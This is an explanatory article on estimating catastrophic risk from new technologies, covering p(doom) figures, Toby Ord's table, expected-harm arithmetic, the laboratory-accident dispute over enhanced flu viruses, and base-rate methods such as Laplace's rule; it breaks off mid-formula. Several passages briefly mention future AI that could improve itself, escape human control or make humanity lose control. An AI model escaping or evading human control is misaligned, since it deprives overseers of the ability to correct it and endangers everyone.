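# Probabilistic reasoning about catastrophic risk from emerging technologies

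## The argument from expected harm and the terms it uses

Probabilistic reasoning about catastrophic risk means estimating the probability that a new technology will cause a global disaster, and using that estimate to decide what to do about the technology. Physicists have done this for particle colliders, biologists for laboratory work on dangerous viruses, and computer scientists for artificial intelligence (AI). Some people argue that a society should slow, limit or ban a technology when the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the harm, outweighs the good the technology would do. Others dispute the estimates, the practice of multiplying them, or the assumption that a ban would help.

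In this debate, an emerging technology is one that is still in development and whose full effects nobody has yet observed. It may already be on sale, as AI chatbots are. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, rates the risk from existing models as "low". He worries about later systems that could improve themselves and escape human control. Restriction means any policy that slows, limits, sets conditions on or bans the development of a technology. The term covers both a licence requirement for one type of experiment and a worldwide ban, so two people who favour restriction may want very different policies.

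A catastrophe is an event that causes harm on a global scale. Researchers set different thresholds for that harm (a common one is the death of 10% of humanity, which today would be more than 800 million people), so a probability of catastrophe means little unless the threshold is stated. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A plague that killed half of all people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow might, even if it killed few people.

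### Frequency and credence

Insurers know the probability of a car crash because they have counted crashes. This kind of probability is a frequency, the number of times an event has happened divided by the number of times it could have. A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it doesn't require past cases. For example, someone can have a credence of 0.1 that a particular treaty will collapse next year, even though it has never collapsed before.

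The philosopher Toby Ord used both in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord separated the scientific numbers in the book, which he was willing to stand by, from his own subjective estimates. Astronomers put the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth at about one in 1.5 million in an average century, and they get there by counting asteroids and measuring orbits. Nobody has counted how often a civilisation survives such an impact by living on stored food. For that step Ord had to use his judgement, and for most other hazards judgement was nearly all he had. These are his estimates:

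| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks (among them nanotechnology and permanent dystopia) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
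| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total. Ord describes his AI estimate as a chance of about 50% that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He warns in his caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA found even that margin surprisingly narrow and thought that uncertainty about orders of magnitude might be appropriate. MichaelA also could not tell whether the AI estimate covers only systems that pursue their own goals or also systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner.

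People who work on AI use the nickname "p(doom)" for credences like Ord's one in ten, which estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. "Doom" has no fixed meaning. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers mean literal extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Estimates also vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

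Critics object to these figures because no observed frequencies support them. Gold (2026) writes in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026) complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that "10%" sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that has no data behind it. Some people who give such figures agree that they are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Ord defends giving numbers anyway because he thinks words are worse. A reader who learns only that a risk is "serious" cannot tell whether the author means one in a million, which may still justify wearing a seatbelt, or one in ten.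 This is a good reason for an author to publish a credence, but it doesn't show that the credence is accurate.

Uncertainty can come from chance or from ignorance. On the standard view in physics, the decay of a radioactive atom is a matter of chance, so more study would not help anyone predict when a given atom will decay. Whether a large asteroid will hit the Earth this century is close to a settled fact, because its path follows from mechanics, and people are uncertain only until they have measured its orbit. Astronomers think they have now found all four of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 10 kilometres. Plotting their paths, without any change in the asteroids themselves, let astronomers lower their estimate of the risk for the next hundred years to no more than a hundredth of the figure for an average century.

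Most of the uncertainty about AI is also ignorance, though the public may not understand it that way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares a p(doom) of 10% with a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios adds that inside an AI company, the same 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. A year of good research could move a 10% credence about AI to 1% or 60% with no change in the technology, whereas a measured crash rate stays roughly the same until engineers change the aircraft. Both kinds of 10% enter the calculation in the same way when a decision cannot wait, but when it can, ignorance is a reason to find out more first.

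### Expected harm

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here each p is the probability of an outcome and each h is the harm if it happens. For example, suppose a hypothetical technology has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 million, and otherwise kills no one. Its expected harm is 10,000 + 100,000 = 110,000 deaths, and the rarer disaster contributes ten times as much to this total as the more common one. The total is an average over the possible outcomes. None of them kills 110,000 people, and in almost 99 cases out of 100 nobody dies.

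In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He was writing in October 2026, after his colleague Jacob Tsimerman had left pure research to work on AI safety and asked him to advise a new institute. The figure is correct if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%, because the world population is somewhat more than eight billion. If it means 0.1% of a 10% risk, the probability falls only to 9.99%, which saves about 800,000 expected lives. Published claims about risk often don't specify which meaning is intended, and here the two results differ by a factor of ten.

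Gowers was writing about safety research, and he says he is far too uncertain to press any particular view of the danger. The same arithmetic applies to a restriction that lowers the probability by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved depends on the size of the reduction, not the starting level, so going from 10% to 9.9% saves as many as going from 0.1% to zero. But the reduction cannot be larger than the starting risk, so someone who puts the whole risk at 0.01% cannot believe that any policy will lower it by 0.1 percentage points.

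Risks also accumulate. If the probability of a catastrophe is r in every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A risk of 0.1% a year therefore comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, over a century. The same formula makes figures for different periods comparable. Ord's one in ten for AI, spread evenly over his hundred years, is about 0.1% a year. Hubinger, in September 2026, gave more than 10% for the next decade, which is more than 1% a year. Both figures pass in conversation as "a ten per cent risk", and one is ten times the other. (They also differ in what they count: Hubinger spoke of the death of all humans, Ord of existential catastrophe, which is broader.)

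The formula assumes that the yearly risk is constant and known. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10 chance that a technology is dangerous, with a risk of 1% every year, and a 9 in 10 chance that it is harmless. The risk in the first year is again 0.1%. The risk over a century is 0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 6.3%, rather than the 9.5% from the formula, because every safe year is some evidence that the technology is harmless. So when a constant rate is unknown, the total risk over a long period is smaller than extrapolating from the first year would suggest.

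### The five premises

A high probability of catastrophe does not by itself justify restriction. The full argument has five premises:

1. The probability premise: without restriction, development of the technology has a non-negligible chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. The size premise: the loss in such a catastrophe would be enormous.
3. The decision premise: people should compare policies by their expected harms and benefits.
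4. The effectiveness premise: restriction would lower the risk.
5. The cost premise: the expected harm that restriction avoids exceeds the benefits that it gives up.

For a single kind of catastrophe the conclusion comes down to an inequality. Restriction is worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > B

where p₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the restriction, p₁ the probability with it, H the harm, and B the value of the benefits forgone, in the same units as H. If a restriction achieved Gowers's cut of 0.1 points and lives were the only thing that mattered, it would be worth having unless it cost more than about eight million lives, say by delaying new medicines. If rival developers would build the same technology anyway, p₀ and p₁ are nearly equal, and the left side is close to zero for any loss short of an astronomical one.

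The p₀ in this inequality is a conditional probability, but most published credences are unconditional. Ord's one in six is his best guess at what will happen, accounting for the efforts he expects people to make once the dangers become obvious. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure is one in three if humanity carries on mostly ignoring the risks, though he admits that "business as usual" is hard to define. Using an all-things-considered p(doom) as p₀ probably understates p₀, because that estimate already accounts for some of the precautions under debate.

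The probability and effectiveness premises are mainly empirical because they concern what would happen under different policies, even if no experiment can settle it. The decision premise is normative because it concerns how people ought to choose. The size and cost premises are partly empirical and partly normative. How many people an engineered virus would kill is an empirical question, but whether extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths, because it also prevents all later generations, is a question of values. Similarly, economists can try to estimate how long a ban would delay a cure, but that estimate doesn't settle how to weigh the patients who miss it against a small reduction in everyone's risk. Calling a probability "non-negligible" also requires a judgement, since a one-in-a-million chance may be negligible for a factory fire but not for human extinction.

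### How the argument became public

Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in 2000, is an early version of the argument for a wide readership. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, feared that engineered organisms, microscopic machines and robots would copy themselves out of control. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance, and he concluded that people should give up some lines of research. Three years later the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, which put the odds that present civilisation would last until 2100 at "no better than 50-50". Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quoted the sentence and expressed more faith in human ingenuity. The publisher's subtitle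 was about a 50/50 threat to humanity's survival, but Rees told the interviewers in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He also doubted that rules against dangerous applications could work worldwide and did not want to lose the benefits of research, so he accepted the premises about probability and size but did not draw Joy's conclusion. Ord's 2020 table later gave a separate number for each hazard, so readers could dispute them one at a time.

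For years such numbers circulated mostly among specialists. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements of this sort since 2023. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and p(doom) became front-page news. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. His colleague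 Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, soon called his colleagues to a briefing on AI's dangers, and the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty, as Gaydio reported. Hubinger's estimate bears on the probability premise, but a case for the treaty also has to show that it would lower the risk and what its drawbacks would be.

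## A worked case: the expected deaths from research on enhanced viruses

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s, but it rarely spread between people. Two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could start to spread between mammals and which genetic changes would warn of this. Each group made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* recounts that the groups submitted their papers in 2011 and that the editors of *Nature* and *Science* asked a US government advisory board for a security review. The board wanted publication halted during the review because it feared the details could help someone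 build a weapon, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they ended it a year later.

Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it endangers nobody. The dispute is about the small part that could produce a virus that is both deadly to people and contagious among them. By 2014, much of the argument was about accidents.

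### Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby wanted the argument to be quantitative. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they offered an "illustrative calculation" for work on contagious, virulent flu.

The estimate starts with the rate of laboratory accidents. From 2004 to 2010, US laboratories that handled the most tightly regulated pathogens reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four containment levels. Those laboratories operated for a total of about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), so the rate was 4 ÷ 2,044, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The true rate at level 3 is probably higher, because the 2,044 also includes laboratories at levels 2 and 4.

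The next input is the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic. A simulation put it at 10 to 20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5 to 60%. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38% of the world's population. For the share of infected people who die, Lipsitch and Inglesby took 60% as the worst case, as in known human cases of H5N1, and 1% for a much weakened virus. Multiplied out, with a world population of 7 billion, the inputs give:

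| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of the world's population infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths if there is a pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

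Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded their figures and published a range of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. They printed 2 million as the lowest death toll of a pandemic, but their inputs give 17 million, and only that figure produces their 2,000. Before rounding, the high result is more than a thousand times the low one, mostly because nobody knows how deadly such a virus would be, an input that alone varies by a factor of 60.

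They noted that the range might be too high, because most such work takes place in laboratories with more protection than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The range might also be too low, because other countries may have weaker standards and the figure counts only deaths. A second set of records, from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. That rate gives a higher estimate of between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

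The risk of a whole research programme also depends on its size. Lynn Klotz, another critic of the research, assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years, or 300 laboratory-years. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, that would mean a 3 to 30% chance of at least one pandemic. Fouchier replied that just over a handful of laboratories did this work. With six laboratories over ten years, the chance would fall to between 0.6 and 7%.

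### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same kind of formula and some of the same accident reports. He concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is one pandemic in about 830 laboratory-years, so the two figures differ by a factor of about 40 million. These are the changes that account for it:

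| What Fouchier changed | Divides the probability by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counted only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the four infections involved a virus, so he took "fewer than one" |
| Counted people instead of laboratories | 3.4 | 10 people had access to his laboratory, against an average of 34 in the US data |
| Sealed cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | 65% efficacy in the general population |
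| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy in earlier studies |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated, treated staff | 100 | His assumption, with reference to earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact or none, instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | His assumption |

The factors in the first five rows make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and those in the last three make its spread 20,000 times less likely. Fouchier also thought the death tolls unrealistic but gave no figure of his own. Such a figure would hardly have mattered, because even with 1.6 billion deaths, his probability gives only 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

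The result in this table depends mostly on three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, which represent the effects of safeguards. Nobody had measured those effects in Rotterdam, where no infection had occurred. Without the three numbers, his estimate becomes one escape in about 330,000 years. With the worst death toll, that is about 5,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, which few people would call negligible.

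In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) first objected to Fouchier's use of zero. If the chance of an infection is r per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing none in n laboratory-years is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r is 3/n. A record with no infections is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any rate up to 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years that limit is 0.15%, not far below the original 0.2%. The correct n would be smaller and the limit higher, because Fouchier had excluded the bacterial infections but kept the years of the laboratories that worked on bacteria.

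They called the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary, and they used clinical studies to estimate that virus shedding would fall by a factor of 5 to 8 rather than 100. They also accused him of double counting, because the 0.2% rate already partly reflects the vaccines and prompt treatment that workers had in many of the laboratories behind it.

Their most damaging point is that some accidents bypass the safeguards. In three incidents that became public in 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent dangerous material out of high containment, believing it was harmless. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff in the laboratory that sends the material don't protect the people who receive it. An unnoticed infection similarly bypasses both drugs and quarantine. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed and that quarantine cuts the spread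 from the other nine by a factor of 100. Average spread then falls by a factor of only about 9.

Such gaps matter more as the estimate gets smaller. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's safeguards don't work as he described and that the top of the original range applies, the total risk is about one in a million per year, some 40,000 times his figure.

In April, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) accepted that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the strains under study, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He did not offer a new total. His complaint that an average over all laboratories is a poor guide to an exceptionally careful one is still fair, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a full assessment should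 give some credit for the extra precautions. But the figure of 33 billion years is for a laboratory where every precaution works as planned.

### What Gryphon Scientific could and could not measure

Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for a risk assessment by people with no stake in the outcome. According to the advisory board, NSABB (2016), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned one from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, along with a separate ethical analysis. Gryphon's model again multiplied the probability of an infection by the probability that it escapes local control and by the harm of a global outbreak.

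The NIH had wanted an absolute level of risk, but Gryphon could only estimate the risk of modified viruses relative to natural ones. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain why in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*. Human error dominates the risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the fan was to fail. Yet they found only one set of error rates from biological laboratories, on animal bites, and had to borrow the others from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had neither a comprehensive record of laboratory accidents nor a count of its high-containment laboratories. Comparing two viruses in the same laboratory avoids much of this problem, because the unknown error rate applies to both and cancels out.

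Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the advisory board in January that only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious flu viruses would cause a local outbreak, and that only a minority of those outbreaks would spread globally. A modified flu virus would be riskier than the 1918 virus, then ranked as the riskiest natural strain, only if it spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected. A month later, in a second presentation with the same title, Casagrande (2016) ranked the 1957 virus as the riskiest natural strain instead, because the 2009 pandemic had left many people with some protection against the 1918 strain. The 1957 virus has a fatality rate of only 0.35%, but it would infect over 100 times as many people.

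Compared with the natural strain, one kind of modified seasonal flu has two to three times the risk of escape and would cause ten times as many deaths, according to Gryphon's method, so its total risk is 20 to 30 times as high. Casagrande did not think this comparison could settle whether to fund the work, because nobody had agreed how much risk was acceptable from the natural strain, and researchers in the same building might be studying something more dangerous.

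Gryphon reported the benefits only in words. Its staff contacted everyone who had published an argument in the debate and interviewed researchers. They then judged some types of work "uniquely critical" (for example, to current vaccine production) and others useful but replaceable. To estimate the lives saved, Gryphon would have needed the probability that an experiment leads to a better vaccine or an earlier warning, the number of people this would save, and the number that the same money would save elsewhere. The benefits are harder to model than the deaths from a laboratory infection, which follow from a few steps that modellers can at least write down, because the benefits depend on later discoveries that nobody has made yet.

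Lipsitch and Inglesby insisted that the experiments be compared with other uses of the money. Those alternatives could also lead to unforeseen discoveries, so the chance of such discoveries is no reason to prefer the dangerous experiments. CDC scientists had reported using mutations from the ferret studies to judge which animal viruses were most threatening, and had sent teams to Cambodia on that basis. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance, and that the 2009 virus lacked one of the main warning signs. To Fouchier's reassurance that viruses adapted to ferrets are usually mild in people, they replied that this would make the experiments safer but also a poor guide to which natural viruses threaten people. If only one such virus in four were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall to a quarter, which is still large on their figures,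 and health officials would be pursuing the wrong virus in three out of four warnings.

### US policy from 2014 to 2026

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful in mammals. The pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on such viruses, by Lipsitch and Inglesby's count. The government lifted it in December 2017 and began to review proposals case by case under a new framework. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the framework applied to enhanced versions of pathogens that are "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in humans. It excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) argued that the government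 should publish its reviews in advance.

*The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* describes how Covid-19 reopened the dispute, partly because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NIH and other agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, and to write stricter rules. The resulting US Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research came out in July 2026. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, calling the policy the first "explicit prohibition" of its kind.

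The policy denies federal money to seven categories of experiment, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the policy appears to cover all pathogens, not only those with pandemic potential. An independent committee is to take over reviews from the funding agencies, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days, until about late November 2026, to issue detailed rules. Meanwhile, 40 projects suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, were to stay suspended.

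Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter control for more than a decade, said that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expected it to discourage all research into infectious disease. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports similar fears that limits on carefully regulated work could weaken preparation for outbreaks. Researchers must also assess the risks and benefits of relevant projects before they apply for funding. Gryphon had eight months for that task and could not assess the risks and benefits in absolute terms.

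### The five premises in this case

On the probability premise, the two sides were closest where they had counts of actual events. They differed by a factor of four over the accident reports, but by a factor of millions over the effect of precautions. A register of accidents and near misses would narrow that gap. Ritterson and Casagrande thought that spending $5 million a year on research and tracking would make a significant difference.

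The size premise holds here without any threat of extinction. The pandemic in Lipsitch and Inglesby's table kills between about 0.24% and 23% of humanity. Only the upper part of that range meets a threshold of 10% of the world population, but most people would consider even the low end, about 17 million deaths, a catastrophe.

Both sides multiplied probabilities, but some participants wanted a different decision rule. Gryphon proposed a ceiling on risk, which an experiment could exceed however useful it was. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) drew on the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for medical research that allows an experiment only if no safer method could achieve the same benefit. An experiment could save more lives than it endangers and still fail that test. The 2026 policy applies another rule, excluding whole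 categories of work from funding.

The premise that a US funding ban would work is weaker than the large death tolls suggest. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands with money from the European Union and the NIH, so a ban could remove only part of his support. It also would not cover privately funded work, which the government could not regulate without Congress. Lipsitch and Inglesby themselves warned that less experienced laboratories abroad might take up the research, and wanted common international rules. A national ban could even raise the risk if the work moved to a less careful laboratory.

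Stopping the research could mean losing protection against natural flu pandemics, which have come about once every 30 years. If the next one had the 1957 fatality rate and infected 24% of 7 billion people, it would kill about 6 million, an average of 200,000 a year. To make up for 2,000 expected deaths, a laboratory-year of research would have to prevent 1% of one year's average toll, which is conceivable, especially if the knowledge stays useful for decades. To make up for 1.4 million, it would have to prevent seven years' worth. On Fouchier's figures, one life saved in 20 years would be enough. The suspension of the tuberculosis projects is harder to justify on any of these estimates. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so stopping that research gives up its benefits for a much smaller reduction in pandemic risk.

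## What the record of past events can and cannot show

Both sides of the virus dispute could start from a count of laboratory infections, though there were only four. Human extinction has never happened, and there have been either zero nuclear wars or one, depending on whether the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki count. Still, a long period without an event makes a high rate hard to believe.

### An event that has never happened

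The 3/n rule, which Lipsitch and Inglesby used against Fouchier's count of zero virus infections, works for any event whose probability r is the same every year. It comes from setting the chance of n quiet years, (1 − r)ⁿ, at 5% and taking logarithms:

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small r, ln(1 − r) is approximately −r, so r ≈ 3/n. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years, so r is about 3/200,000, or 1 in 67,000 a year. At any higher yearly risk of extinction, fewer than one species in twenty would last as long as humans have.

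This is only an upper limit. The true rate could be a thousand times lower and the record would look the same. The limit also falls too slowly for a clean record to settle an argument about a new technology. Ten years without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to 26% a year (the shortcut gives 30%, because it is rough for short records). Lowering the limit to Ord's figure of about 0.1% a year would take some 3,000 years of safe AI.

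### Natural extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applied this reasoning to all natural causes of extinction together. The length of human survival is evidence about all of these hazards, including any that nobody has thought of, which adding up the known hazards would leave out.

They compared each possible extinction rate with a rate of practically zero, one in 100 million a year. If a rate made humanity's survival so far ten times less likely, they ruled it out with modest confidence. If it made survival a million times less likely, they ruled it out with near certainty. The bounds depend on where the record begins:

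| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk below (modest confidence) | Yearly risk below (near certainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

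Other records are consistent with the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year. The highest fossil estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for one species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Geologists know of 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. By one estimate, a supervolcanic eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occurs every 17,000 years, so the bound would be wrong if each were likely to kill everyone. But people in South Africa thrived both before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, which was 74,000 years ago.

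All these bounds assume that the danger has not grown. Nobody faced a nuclear weapon or an engineered virus in the first 199,900 years of the record, so those years are no test of either. Some dangers are partly natural and partly modern. For example, aircraft can spread a natural disease that would once have died out in a single valley. The bounds still help a little with these dangers. Someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction by a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound.

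Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that man-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but their argument for this is much weaker than their bounds on natural risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, which is only an assumption, the extinction risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, well above the upper bound on natural risk. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds of war at 1 in 100, according to Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*. With Bundy's figure, the extinction risk falls to 1 in 100,000, which is below that bound.

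### Laplace's rule and the years since 1945

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. For nuclear war, Scoblic and Mandel (2022) put the base rate at zero, since nobody has ever fought one, and add that the risk is obviously not zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. After S events in T trials, it puts the probability of an event in the next trial at

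(S + 1) / (T + 2)

The rule follows from treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible (a uniform prior), updating on the trials, and taking the average. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record, so the answer is never exactly zero.

Between August 1945 and August 2026, 81 years went by without a nuclear attack. The rule gives 1/83, or 1.2%, for the following year, and an even chance that the run lasts another 82 years. Other choices give other answers:

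| Starting point and prior | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|
| August 1945, uniform prior | 1.2% |
| January 1945, so that the record includes one year with an attack | 2.4% |
| 1949, when a second country had the bomb | 1.3% |
| 1991, the end of the Cold War | 2.7% |
| August 1945, with a prior that puts the first year's risk at 2% | 0.8% |
| August 1945, with a prior that puts the first year's risk at 0.1% | 0.09% |

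Each starting date in the table is defensible. Starting in 1949 makes sense because a war between nuclear powers was impossible before then. Someone who thinks the end of the Cold War fundamentally changed the risk should start in 1991, but the shorter record provides less evidence of safety.

The prior matters even more. With no years on record, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, so in August 1945 it would have put the chance of another nuclear attack within a year at 50%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule therefore gives too high a probability for almost anything unprecedented. The post proposes 1/(N + M + 2) after N quiet years, with M chosen to give a sensible figure for the first year. For nuclear war, that figure could come from how often the two strongest powers of the day have gone to war. This is an improvement, but the result now depends on the choice of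 M. After 81 quiet years, an estimate that began at 50% has fallen a great deal but is still 13 times higher than one that began at 0.1%, which has barely changed.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, found another weakness in the rule, which is that its forecast depends on the unit of time. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Counting in decades gives one quiet trial and a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next ten years. Counting in years gives 48%, and with ever shorter units the answer approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit, which puts the chance of an event in the next t years, after T quiet ones, at t/(T + t). For nuclear attack over the next decade, after 81 quiet years, that is 10/91, or 11%. The unit makes little difference there because the record is long compared with the forecast, but it can change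 the answer considerably for a technology that is three years old.

### Near misses

When the record contains few or no disasters, counting near misses can provide more evidence. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* cites a list of eighteen close calls caused by accidents. In 1960, early warning systems reported with "99.9% certainty" that Russian missiles were coming. Officers eventually worked out that the radar had picked up the rising moon. A year later, a US bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two nuclear bombs went through three of its four arming steps.

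The yearly chance of an accidental war is then

near misses per year × chance that a near miss leads to war

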